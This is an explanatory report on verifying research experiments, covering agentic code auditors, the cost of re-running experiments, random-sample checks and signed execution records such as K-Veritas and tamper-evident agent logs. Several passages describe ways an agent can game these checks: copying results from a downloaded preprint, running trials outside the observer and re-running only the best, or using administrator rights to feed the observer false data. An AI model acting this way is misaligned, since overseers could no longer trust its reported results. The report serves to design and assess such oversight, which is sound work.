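Some tools look for errors mainly by reading. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers with their code, which was available for 87. The agent flagged 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers, with a median of seven per paper. Most involved missing code or a method that differed from its description. Only 8% of papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

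Eleven machine learning researchers examined 120 of the findings. They judged two incorrect and another ten trivial, a low rate of false alarms for work of this kind. Iversen and colleagues had a separate agent try to refute each finding first. About half of the findings came with a small program that a reviewer could run to confirm the problem. The study doesn't establish how many errors the agent missed.

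*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that users had reported on GitHub when trying to reproduce machine learning papers, and asked agents to predict them without running the code. The best agent raised a related problem for about 90% of the papers. This is encouraging for using agents as a quick check before submission, but users tend to report code that crashes, and few would notice code that runs but gives a wrong answer.

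*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared reading with other checks on reports with known faults. Dong took 74 correct programs for small scientific calculations, wrote a report on each one's output, and made a faulty copy of every report. For 49 of the copies, the report, the results file and the log disagreed, while for the other 25 the same false number appeared in all three.

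An ordinary program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 consistent ones, in which the false number appeared in every file. A language model that read the files caught 23 of the 25, although two of those findings rested on wrong calculations. The model usually worked out from the code what the result should be, which was possible because the programs were small. In one case, it calculated that a result should be 1 when the report gave 1,000. No model could work out the result of a week-long training run this way, so for most machine learning experiments, somebody would have to execute the code to expose a consistent false report.

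Dong also re-ran the programs and compared the outputs automatically, but this missed four faults in numbers close to zero. The comparison function he used ignores very small absolute differences, so a tiny result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still count as a match.

The language model also flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were supposed to be correct. Dong read each objection and found that four were wrong and eight were right, because he had made mistakes when building the test. Measuring an auditor's false alarms requires this kind of check, because otherwise some correct objections will be counted as false alarms.

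### What if the author and the checker share a model?

If the same model writes an experiment and checks it, it may misunderstand the task in the same way twice. Suppose each of two checks misses 30% of faults. Together they miss 9% if their misses are independent, and 30% if they always miss the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, they miss 19.5%, so the second check catches about a third of the faults the first one missed, instead of the 70% it would catch if the misses were independent.

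When an agent only runs a script and compares two numbers, its beliefs about the experiment have little influence on the result, because the computer produces it. They have much more influence when the agent rebuilds an experiment from its description, repairs broken code or decides whether an output supports a claim. For example, an agent that sees nothing wrong with scaling the data before separating the test set could make that mistake in an experiment and repeat it in the rebuilt version.

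Dong's study has the most direct evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. A small Claude model wrote short programs, and hidden tests showed which were faulty. Dong then had auditors from the same company and from a different one read each program eight times.

| What counts as an objection | GPT-5.6 Terra: faulty code / correct code | Claude Sonnet 4.6: faulty code / correct code |
|---|---|---|
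| Only findings serious enough to block the code | 30.0% / 16.0% | 3.6% / 3.3% |
| Any finding | 34.5% / 19.3% | 59.1% / 34.0% |

The first row suggests that the Claude auditor missed nearly all the errors made by another Claude model. The second row suggests another explanation, because Claude raised more objections than GPT but rarely rated them as serious. The auditors also ran with different settings. Claude's produced nearly the same answer at every reading, so repetition helped it less. Dong therefore treats the gap as a difference between two set-ups and doesn't claim that it measures bias towards a model's own family.

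The results on harder scientific code fit the theory of shared errors better. The small Claude model that had written the code also audited it, and flagged about 26% of faulty programs and 18% of correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT flagged 73% and 36%. But the Claude model was weaker than the GPT auditor and might have done just as badly on code it hadn't written. A fair test would have two equally capable models each audit both models' code, with the same settings and the same rate of false alarms.

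Using another company's model doesn't guarantee independence either. Three auditors, two of them Claude models, missed 57 of the 110 faulty short programs in every reading. For 44 of those 57, two AI raters judged that the task description didn't specify the right answer. Adding more companies' models won't help much with such cases. The same would apply to a paper with a vague methods section, because every agent rebuilding the experiment would have to guess.

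The choice of judge can also change the outcome. When a second company's model re-graded some of the submissions in Lee and colleagues' study, it passed twice as many. The ICML event used one judge for every logbook, so any error in how that model understood the task could skew thousands of verdicts in the same direction. Where possible, a program that compares numbers is a better safeguard because it doesn't have to judge whether the experiment was sensible.

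### What should people still check?

Abid argues that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions, interpret long runs and assess results that aren't numerical. An agent's report could make that work easier. Wu and colleagues asked eight researchers to review artifacts with and without reports from ARTIFACTCOPILOT. Reviewers with a report were more confident (an average of 4.06 out of 5, versus 3.63) and found it helpful for locating evidence.

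In 15 of the 16 reviews with a report, the reviewer reached the same decision as the agent. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reports were consistent with the reviewers' own judgement. It could equally mean that the reviewers followed the report, and the study had too few reviews to tell. A committee could test this by secretly including some reports with deliberate errors and counting how many its reviewers caught.

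Claims on which agents disagree are a good place for human reviewers to start. At the ICML event, 405 claims received conflicting verdicts, far fewer than the 35,908 claims that Abid reports the event examined. Agents that agree may share a mistake, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the undisputed verdicts. If they checked 100 and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the undisputed verdicts were wrong.

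## What does re-execution cost, and when is it impossible?

A reviewer for a supercomputing conference spends about 13 hours checking an artifact. If the experiment includes a week of training on eight GPUs, renting them adds about $3,700. Many experiments need far less computing. Others cannot be re-run at any price because the data is private, a company has withdrawn the model, or only the authors own the hardware. Conferences can save money by re-running only part of an experiment or a random sample of experiments, but both approaches leave some faults undetected.

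### How much does one re-run cost?

The 13-hour figure comes from SC21, a large supercomputing conference held in 2021. *Expanding the Scope of Artifact Evaluation at HPC Conferences* (Malik, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the 48-member evaluation committee, taken after the evaluation. The 14 members who replied had spent up to 30 hours on a single artifact. Each had received three or four artifacts, which took 40 to 50 hours in total, and most would have preferred two.

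People's time was also the larger expense when Olszewski and colleagues tried to run machine learning code from security papers. The *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* puts the effort at about eight person-years and 10,000 CPU-hours, which a single processor could complete in 14 months. But the group stopped each training run after ten hours, and with longer runs GPUs soon cost more than people.

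In mid-October 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for training, cost $2.74 per GPU-hour in completed deals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. These figures give a reasonable price range, but they come from different data, so a conference couldn't count on the gap between them as a discount.

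| Experiment | GPU-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run on 8 GPUs for a week | 1,344 | $3,700 | $4,700 |
| Five such runs of a new method and five of the baseline | 13,440 | $36,800 | $47,400 |
| One training run on 64 GPUs for 30 days | 46,080 | $126,300 | $162,700 |

These amounts cover rent for runs that work the first time. If the package is poor, the reviewer may pay for the same steps several times. For comparison, each participant in the ICML reproduction event got $20 of free credit, which would rent one H100 for about seven hours.

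A conference with enough money may still find no GPUs to rent. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026 in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Its price index hardly moved between February and March, so a committee watching only the price would not have noticed the shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) compares the search for GPUs early that year to booking seats on "the last flight out". The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* later describes a sudden surplus, so the shortage seems to have eased.

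Time also limits re-execution. A 30-day training run doesn't fit into the 12 or 13 days that EuroSys reviewers had after their first checks in 2025. Using more GPUs would shorten the run, but that often means changing the batch size, which can change the result.

### When is a re-run impossible?

In the SC21 survey, 57% of the reviewers, presumably eight of the 14, could not find adequate hardware. Many artifacts may have needed machines that reviewers could not easily use. Of the descriptions that authors submitted, 20 mentioned Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and 15 mentioned Cori, another government machine. Only four mentioned Chameleon or CloudLab, the academic clouds that reviewers can use most easily. Supercomputing centres approve users individually, so each new evaluation chair has to apply again.

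Even so, 38 of the 50 SC21 papers that sought the badge for reproduced results received it. The conference made the badge easier to earn by accepting approximately the same behaviour on whatever hardware was available, much as SIGMOD does.

That approach doesn't work when the hardware is the subject of the experiment. The *Report on Challenges* notes that reviewers may need to match a processor's model number, firmware and driver version. Energy studies need power meters that most shared machines lack, and a manufacturer may let researchers test an unreleased chip only under a non-disclosure agreement. *Artifact Evaluation for Distributed Systems* (Saleh Sedghpour, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) adds that computers adjust themselves during an experiment, for instance by slowing the processor when it gets hot, so two identical machines can give different timings. This matters more for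 a claim about training speed than for one about accuracy, which usually depends much less on the machine.

If only the authors have the hardware, reviewers can log in remotely, but export controls may restrict which countries those reviewers can come from. D'Elia and colleagues propose that conferences publish a list of the hardware reviewers have. Authors would then have to make their artifact run on that hardware or provide access to a machine that can run it. The *Report on Challenges* suggests that owners of rare machines set aside a "reproducibility month" for outside checks.

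Private data is harder to work around. A hospital may refuse to let a reviewer see patient records, however secure the reviewer's computer is. Running the code on made-up records shows that it works but doesn't verify the published numbers. The hospital could run the code itself and send back the score, but the reviewer would then have to trust the hospital. Other data is public but impossible to collect again, such as people's answers to a survey in a particular month. D'Elia and colleagues recommend publishing the raw answers in full so that others can at least check them for errors.

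Re-running an experiment on a closed model depends on the company that hosts the model on its own servers. If the company withdraws the model, a problem that Angermeir and colleagues ran into, the code stops working and the reason is obvious. An update under the same name is more confusing, because the code still runs but may return a different score, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the authors made a mistake. More GPUs would not help, because the company has not released the model's weights.

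Authors can reduce the damage by saving every prompt and response. A reviewer can then score the responses again and catch a faulty grader or a copying error. But rescoring gives no evidence that the model produced those responses.

### What do cheaper checks leave untested?

The most common substitute for a full run is a shortened experiment. According to secartifacts, PETS authors who supply one should still include instructions and expected results for the full version. How much a reviewer can conclude from the short version depends on what they compare it with.

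Suppose the original training run had 100,000 steps, and the authors logged the model's error throughout. A reviewer can run the first 5,000 steps and compare the error at step 5,000 with the log. In the week-long example above, this costs about $184 instead of $3,700, and it tests the code, data and settings together. The reviewer must keep the original 100,000-step schedule and stop at step 5,000. Training programs usually lower the learning rate (how far each step changes the model) as they go, so compressing the schedule into 5,000 steps would make it a different experiment.

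The short run can't confirm the final score, and a method that leads at step 5,000 may have fallen behind by step 100,000. If the authors saved the model at regular intervals, the reviewer could instead start from the copy saved at step 60,000 and train to step 65,000. Choosing the stretch at random makes it harder to prepare one convincing section in advance, though the reviewer still has to trust the starting copy.

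Systems researchers also run experiments on substitutes for the full system. Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues distinguish emulation, which builds a smaller version of the real system, from simulation, which models the system in a program. Evaluations of distributed systems seem to rely mainly on simulation, because emulation takes more equipment and work. D'Elia and colleagues warn that with emulation, the committee may not be evaluating what the authors did.

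Scoring a saved model again is far cheaper than retraining it. Rescoring costs about $5 if it takes two GPU-hours, and it will usually expose a wrong number in the results table. But it doesn't show how the model was produced. A model that was trained on the test data, or chosen as the best of 20 attempts, would get the same score again.

A third option is to re-run only the experiment that decides whether the paper's main claim holds. If a paper reports 40 week-long runs, repeating them all costs about $147,000, while one run of the new method and one of the baseline cost about $7,400. If the difference between the two is small, five runs of each would be safer, at $36,800. This option leaves the paper's other claims untested. It would also be safer for the referees to pick the experiment, because authors who pick it can put all their care into that one comparison.

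The *Report on Challenges* also recommends "meta-computations", extra calculations that test whether a program behaves as it should. For example, a reviewer could replace every test image with random noise. If the model still labels 90% of them correctly, it must be getting the answers from somewhere else, perhaps the file names. This test takes little more computation than scoring the model again, and it can reveal a fault that an exact re-run would repeat.

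| Check | Cost in the example | Main thing left untested |
|---|---|---|
| First 5% of one training run | $184 | The final score |
| Scoring the saved model | $5 | How the authors trained and chose the model |
| One run each of method and baseline | $7,400 | Other claims, and luck in either run |
| Noise test on the saved model | $5 | Faults that do not affect this test |

### How many experiments should a random check include?

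A conference or laboratory can also save money by choosing experiments at random. Suppose that a share f of them are faulty. One randomly chosen experiment is sound with probability 1 − f, and k of them are all sound with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the experiments are faulty (f = 5%), 59 re-runs give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. This assumes that re-running a faulty experiment always exposes the fault, which is too optimistic. If it exposes the fault with probability d, f × d replaces f in the formula. With d = 50%, each re-run has a 2.5% chance of finding a fault, and the checker needs 119 re-runs for the same 95% chance.

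| Share of experiments that are faulty | Re-runs needed if each exposes every fault | If it exposes half | If it exposes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 20% | 14 | 29 | 149 |

The last column is relevant to agents, because a re-run tends to repeat the mistakes they make in designing experiments.

The formula assumes that a sound experiment never fails its re-run by accident and that the pool is large. In a pool of only 200 experiments with ten faulty ones, 51 re-runs would be enough, because each one noticeably shrinks the pool. The experiments must also be chosen at random, and the people or agents being checked must not know the selection in advance. If they know which 59 experiments will be re-run, they can take care over those and neglect the rest.

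The sample has to come from the whole pool. One faulty data script can spoil every experiment in a project, so 59 experiments from a single project might all be faulty or all be sound.

More re-runs also can't make up for a check that can't detect one kind of fault. "Exposes half" could mean that every fault has an even chance of being exposed, or that re-runs always expose invented numbers and never expose leaked test data, with equal numbers of each. The checker needs 119 re-runs in both cases, but in the second, even 10,000 would never find a leak.

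If 50 of 1,000 experiments are faulty, a perfect check of a random 59 will find three on average and miss 47. Someone who submits a single false result has about a 6% chance of having it checked. Random checks are therefore a poor way to remove false results from a literature written by thousands of separate groups. They are more useful when one agent ran all the experiments, because a mistake in one is a reason to look for the same mistake in the others.

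Each week-long re-run costs $3,700, so 59 would cost about $217,000, 119 would cost $438,000, and all 1,000 would cost $3.7 million. The 59 would also take 767 hours of work, at the 13 hours per artifact reported from SC21. A sensible compromise would be to score all 1,000 saved models again, for about $5,500, and retrain only the sample.

### Is a signature cheaper?

Signing off on an agent's experiment is quick, but the review that makes the signature worth having takes time. Suppose a scientist needs two hours to read an experiment's code and logs before signing. Reviewing ten experiments a month would take 20 hours. Reviewing a thousand would take 2,000 hours, the full working time of 12 or 13 people, and an agent could produce that many without anyone hiring more scientists.

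The random check needs 59 re-runs whether the pool holds 1,000 experiments or 10,000, because it relies on sampling. A signer can sample too. Reading 59 randomly chosen experiments would take 118 hours, and the same formula would apply, with d as the chance that a reader notices a fault. The signer should then state that they read only 59, because signing each of the other 941 in a pool of 1,000 would suggest that they had reviewed those as well.

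Whether it is cheaper to read an experiment's code or re-run it depends mostly on the experiment's size. If a scientist's time costs $100 an hour, two hours of reading cost $200, as much as renting an H100 for 73 hours. A one-hour experiment is therefore much cheaper to re-run than to read, if the re-run is scripted. For the week-long training run, reading costs $200 and re-running costs $3,700. Since the two checks catch different faults, it makes sense to re-run small experiments routinely and to read the code of a large one before paying to repeat it.

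### What changes inside one laboratory?

Many of these obstacles disappear if the laboratory that ran an experiment also re-runs it. A colleague there can use the private data, the unreleased chip and the original software without a non-disclosure agreement or a remote login. They can also start the day after the agent finishes, before any library has changed or the result appears in a paper.

Re-running an experiment uses GPU time even when the laboratory pays no rental fees. D'Elia and colleagues point out that research groups already compete for shared machines within their own laboratories, so a week spent repeating an old experiment can't be used for a new one. A laboratory could do some re-runs in idle hours, but a team with a deadline will be tempted to skip them.

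An internal check would still catch many problems. One presenter at the workshop behind the *Report on Challenges* had studied artifacts from the 2024 supercomputing conference and found that most authors had never run their own. A colleague who follows the instructions on a clean machine would notice a missing file before a volunteer spent time on it. The report recommends using different hardware from the original where possible, because the original machine may already have settings that the authors forgot to write down.

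The checker's familiarity with the laboratory also makes the result weaker evidence. If everyone there uses the same evaluation library, a bug in it will affect both runs. On a shared disk, the second run may load the first run's saved results and match them without computing anything. The checker may also share a manager with the authors and want the paper accepted.

A laboratory can remove the technical part of this problem by starting each re-run in a fresh container that has no access to the earlier output. For the personal part, it needs rules that someone outside the project should draw the sample and that the checker should not report to the person whose result is at stake. GLP's quality assurance units follow a similar principle.

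Those rules still allow the laboratory to leave a failed re-run unreported. It could let outsiders repeat a few of its checks, chosen at random from a full list that includes the failures. The outsiders would need access to the data and machines for only a handful of experiments, which a hospital or chip maker might accept more readily than opening everything to a volunteer committee.

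## Can signed execution records replace re-execution?

A signed execution record cannot replace a re-run, because it documents what happened once, on one machine. But it can provide evidence that the published number came from a particular run, which a re-run cannot do. Signed records are therefore most useful when nobody can repeat the experiment.

### Could the code produce the result, or did it?

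In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) argue that artifact evaluation shows that code can produce results, but not that it produced the ones in the paper. An author could submit working code with plausible output while the paper's numbers came from a different, luckier run. To show how little a results table proves, they printed two for the same kind of language model and asked readers to pick the real one, though both were fake.

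Keita and Homan want conferences to require "experiment nonrepudiation". In computer security, nonrepudiation means that somebody cannot later deny an action, such as sending a message. They use it to mean that a tamper-evident record ties the reported numbers to one run, and that the author cannot alter or deny the record afterwards.

If a reviewer re-runs the code and gets the published accuracy, most readers will not care much whether the author's own run took place. It matters more when the numbers differ. For example, Angermeir and colleagues could not reproduce a code translation study that reported a result of 79.9%. A signed record made during the original study could have shown whether the authors' software printed that number.

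The statistical test in the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues covered only availability, so Keita and Homan are less fair to artifact committees when they cite the study as evidence that committees did not make artifacts more functional either.

### How K-Veritas records a run

Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, a tool that relies on two standard cryptographic methods, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. Finding two inputs with the same digest must be computationally infeasible, according to NIST's *hash function*. A digital signature, as NIST's *digital signature* defines it, lets others verify where data came from and that nobody has changed it. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

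K-Veritas works in six steps:

1. The author adds a short prefix to the command that starts the experiment. The code stays the same.
2. An observer program on the author's computer hashes the source files.
3. During the run, the observer saves everything the experiment prints, picks out the metrics, and samples the activity of the processor, memory, GPU and disk.
4. When the run ends, the observer hashes the source files again and combines the whole record into one 64-character digest.
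5. An outside service signs the digest with a private key that the author never holds.
6. The author receives a signed report and an archive of the source files. Anyone can check the report without an account.

If the author later changes an accuracy of 79.0% to 84.2% in the record, the digest changes and the signature no longer matches. If the author changes it only in the paper, a reviewer can find the discrepancy by comparing the paper with the record.

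Keita and Homan would accept other tools with the same six properties.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Passivity | The observer does not change the experiment |
| Data blindness | The observer never accesses the dataset, though it may record its size |
| Execution-binding | The record links the metrics to one run, with hardware activity that fits the claim |
| Tamper-evidence | Any later change to the record invalidates the signature |
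| Author-key separation | The author does not hold the signing key |
| Independent verifiability | Anyone can check the record without trusting the author |

K-Veritas seems to break its own rule on data blindness, as literally worded, because it includes hashes of data files that the author withholds, and a program has to read a file to hash it. The data still never leaves the author's machine.

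Keita and Homan also state the guarantee as a formula:

Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

R is the record of the run the observer witnessed, and R\* is the record that somebody presents with the signature σ\*. The left side is the probability that a false record passes the check. This is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two inputs with the same digest, both of which are practically zero.

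The formula does not cover people who can deceive the observer. The service can't detect such deception because it receives only a digest of the record. Its signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the service signed it, but the record's accuracy at that moment depends on software running on the author's own computer.

### A published example

One public K-Veritas record covers an independent reproduction of llama2.c, an open-source program for training small language models. The run trained a 15-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of short stories.

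| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Date and duration | 8 October 2026, 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Runs | One started and kept, none failed or interrupted |
| Result | Validation loss of 1.1907 at step 14,000 |
| Random seed | 1337, in the first line of output |
| GPU | One Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti, with use peaking at 99% |
| Source files | 66 tracked, none changed by the end of the run |
| Data | 50 files withheld, but hashed |
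| Coherence score | 0.50, rated "coherent" |

If a paper reported a validation loss of 1.1907 for this model, a reviewer could match the number to this run in minutes. The record also gives good reason to think a GPU did substantial work. But it doesn't show that the validation stories were absent from the training data.

The coherence score measures whether the hardware readings rise and fall together, as they should if they come from one computation. Keita and Homan call it one signal among many and give no figures for how often it catches a fake run or flags a genuine one. The sampling rate is also unclear. They describe one reading per second, which would give about 8,580 over this run, but the record contains 7,200. Another record has 3,136 readings from a run of just over five minutes, or about ten per second.

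A third record covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds. Its signature is valid, but it shows no measurable processor time or GPU use, and K-Veritas reports that it has too few readings to judge coherence. A script that only printed stored numbers could leave a similar record, so a reviewer would have to read the archived code to find out what the evaluation did. A conference that checked only the signature would miss this problem.

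### Recording an agent's actions

*ScientistOne* (2026) finds that existing autonomous research systems can produce professional-looking papers without any way to trace the numbers to particular runs. K-Veritas has a separate mode for recording agents. Before the session starts, its designers or operators specify which actions the log must cover, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of sub-agents. The software commits an entry for each specified action before it can take effect.

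Each entry identifies the agent and contains digests of the action's content. It also contains a link calculated from the entry and the link before it:

link_j = Hash(entry_j, link_(j−1))

The outside service signs the start of the chain and the final link. Suppose an agent takes 3,000 actions, and its operator later deletes action 1,200, a training run with a disappointing score. Every later link depends on that entry, so the remaining entries no longer produce the signed final link, and anyone who checks the chain can see where it breaks.

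Committing the entry before the action matters because a chain can't protect an entry that never reaches it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a similar chain that detected every edit, deletion and reordering in tests, with no false alarms. But the paper explicitly does not guarantee that every action reaches the recorder. Keita and Homan say that instructing an agent to log its own actions is not enough, since a bug could let it act without logging the action.

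The recording itself adds little delay and takes little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median delay of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. For 3,000 actions, that is about 0.14 seconds and 1.5 megabytes.

Even a complete log may leave out details. If an agent uses one tool call to run a script that trains 20 models and prints only the best score, the log may contain one entry for all 20. The reviewer would have to read the script to learn about the other 19.

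### What can a valid record hide?

A flawed experiment passes verification if it was actually run. If test data leaked into the training set, K-Veritas will record the inflated score, just as a re-run would reproduce it.

Runs outside the observer also stay hidden. K-Veritas counts every run that starts under it, including failures, which makes it harder to discard bad results. But an agent could try 20 equally good configurations without the observer, pick the one that scored best by chance, and repeat it under the observer with the same seed. The record would accurately show one run, one result and no failures.

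A plan signed in advance would help reviewers notice missing runs. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes a system in which a signed list sets out every expected run of an evaluation before the work begins. If the list contains 20 runs and only one arrives, a reviewer knows that 19 are missing. However, the system can't detect a run that somebody prevents from reaching it, and a plan written after private trials can omit them.

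A person who controls the operating system or firmware can give the observer false information, and someone who steals the service's signing key can approve any record. Keita and Homan accept both limits but argue that K-Veritas still makes fraud harder, because inventing a result now takes only a text editor, while faking a record would take real computation or control of the machine. This argument is reasonable for casual fraud but weaker when an agent has administrator rights on the computer that runs the observer, so a laboratory should keep the observer outside the agent's control.

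Keita and Homan have an interest in the proposal because they built the tool they recommend, K-Veritas. They call it the "official" implementation of a standard they are also proposing, and they give it a tick in every row of their comparison with checklists, artifact evaluation and other approaches. Its registry held 43 records when they wrote the paper. No independent test of the tool seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so there is little evidence of how it would handle thousands of submissions or determined attackers. Keita and Homan suggest that conferences make records voluntary at first and compulsory within three to eight years, under an independent non-profit.

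### Can hardware provide stronger evidence?

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares a software-signed agent log to an aircraft crew's logbook. The log may be truthful and tamper-evident, but it comes from the system under investigation. Hardware attestation is meant to work more like a sealed flight recorder. A chip measures the software loaded on the machine and signs the measurement with a key built into the hardware, so an outsider can check that the machine started with the expected program.

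Sokolov linked such a measurement to an agent's log and tested the combination on an emulated chip. The check flagged a changed model measurement and rejected a forged result. The test shows that the protocol can work, but not how secure it would be on real hardware.

Running an evaluation this way can be expensive. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran benchmarks on a small Llama model inside a protected part of an ordinary processor. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an unprotected GPU. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares an unprotected processor with the GPU.) Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times, though such GPUs could not work together at the time. Nvidia's protection now covers systems with several GPUs, according to *Benchmarking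 Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Most attestation measures only the state of the machine at the start. If an attacker replaces the model's weights afterward, the evidence will still look correct. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, built a monitor that checks during execution whether anything except the requested operation has written to the output. With the monitor, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The tests ran only simple models, which is far from training a large one.

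Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a computation was correct, without revealing its data or relying on a trusted chip. But Chantasantitam and colleagues cite overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest machine learning models.

Physical access is another weakness. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports an attack that used hardware attached to the machine to defeat the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. This is a serious problem if a laboratory owns the computer whose records are meant to check its work. The laboratory could rent a machine instead, but readers would then have to trust the cloud company to keep it physically secure.

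Some designs still re-execute part of the work. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protected processor leaves most of the training to an ordinary GPU and recomputes a random sample of the GPU's work. This takes less computation than repeating the whole run and does not require trusting the GPU.

### What if the institution signs?

In the social sciences, the TRACE project has the organisation that runs the computer sign the record. *TROV* (Li, McPhillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled system that records which files existed before and after each computation, and can certify conditions such as a lack of internet access. Certifying that an agent had no internet access would be useful, since one agent in Baek and Pradel's tests downloaded a preprint to copy its results.

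Signed execution records suit experiments that outsiders can't repeat. Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, reports that 62% of the 384 papers assessed by the American Economic Association's data editor in 2025 used data with access restrictions. A central bank or university data centre could run the code where the data already is and certify the process, but it would not vouch for the science or confirm that the package was complete.

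The author no longer controls the machine, which removes a major weakness of K-Veritas. But the signature is only as independent as the organisation that issues it. A data centre usually has no stake in a particular paper, whereas an AI company that certifies its own agents' experiments does.

*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) proposes a much simpler check. Authors would submit their ordinary training logs, the model's outputs and the scoring code, and reviewers would compare the logs with the submitted paper and recompute the scores. In a small trial with five reviewers, recomputing took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. *Position* acknowledges that authors could forge the output files, so the method is better suited to catching honest mistakes than fraud. A conference could adopt it without new hardware or a signing service.

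### A signature, a record and a re-run compared

The three checks answer different questions about the same result.

| Question | Person's signature | Machine-signed record | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer for the result? | The signer | Nobody | Nobody |
| Did the published number come from a particular run? | Only on the signer's word | Yes, if the observer and machine are trustworthy | No |
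| Does the code give the result again? | No | No | Yes |
| Were there other runs? | Only if the signer checked | Yes, but only those under the observer | No |
| Was the experiment well designed? | Only if the signer judged it | No | No |

A digital signature made with a scientist's key does not automatically provide the accountability in the first column. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that the holder of a key signed something from proof that a person understood and intended the consequences. Cryptography can provide the first kind of proof, but providing the second remains an open problem. If a laboratory's software signs every agent's report overnight with the director's key, the signatures don't show whether the director read any of the reports.

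Records and re-runs are more informative together. Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy and a re-run gives 71%. Without a record, a reviewer can't tell whether the authors invented the number, copied it from another experiment or had a lucky seed. If a trustworthy record shows that the original run printed 80%, the authors probably didn't invent the number, and the reviewer can compare the two runs' seeds, software versions and hardware. If the record shows 71%, the paper misreported the original result.

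When nobody can repeat a run, because a company has withdrawn the model or the training took 30 days on 64 GPUs, a signed record may be the best evidence available. But it covers only one run, so if the new method beat the baseline by a single point, readers can't tell from the record whether it would do so again.
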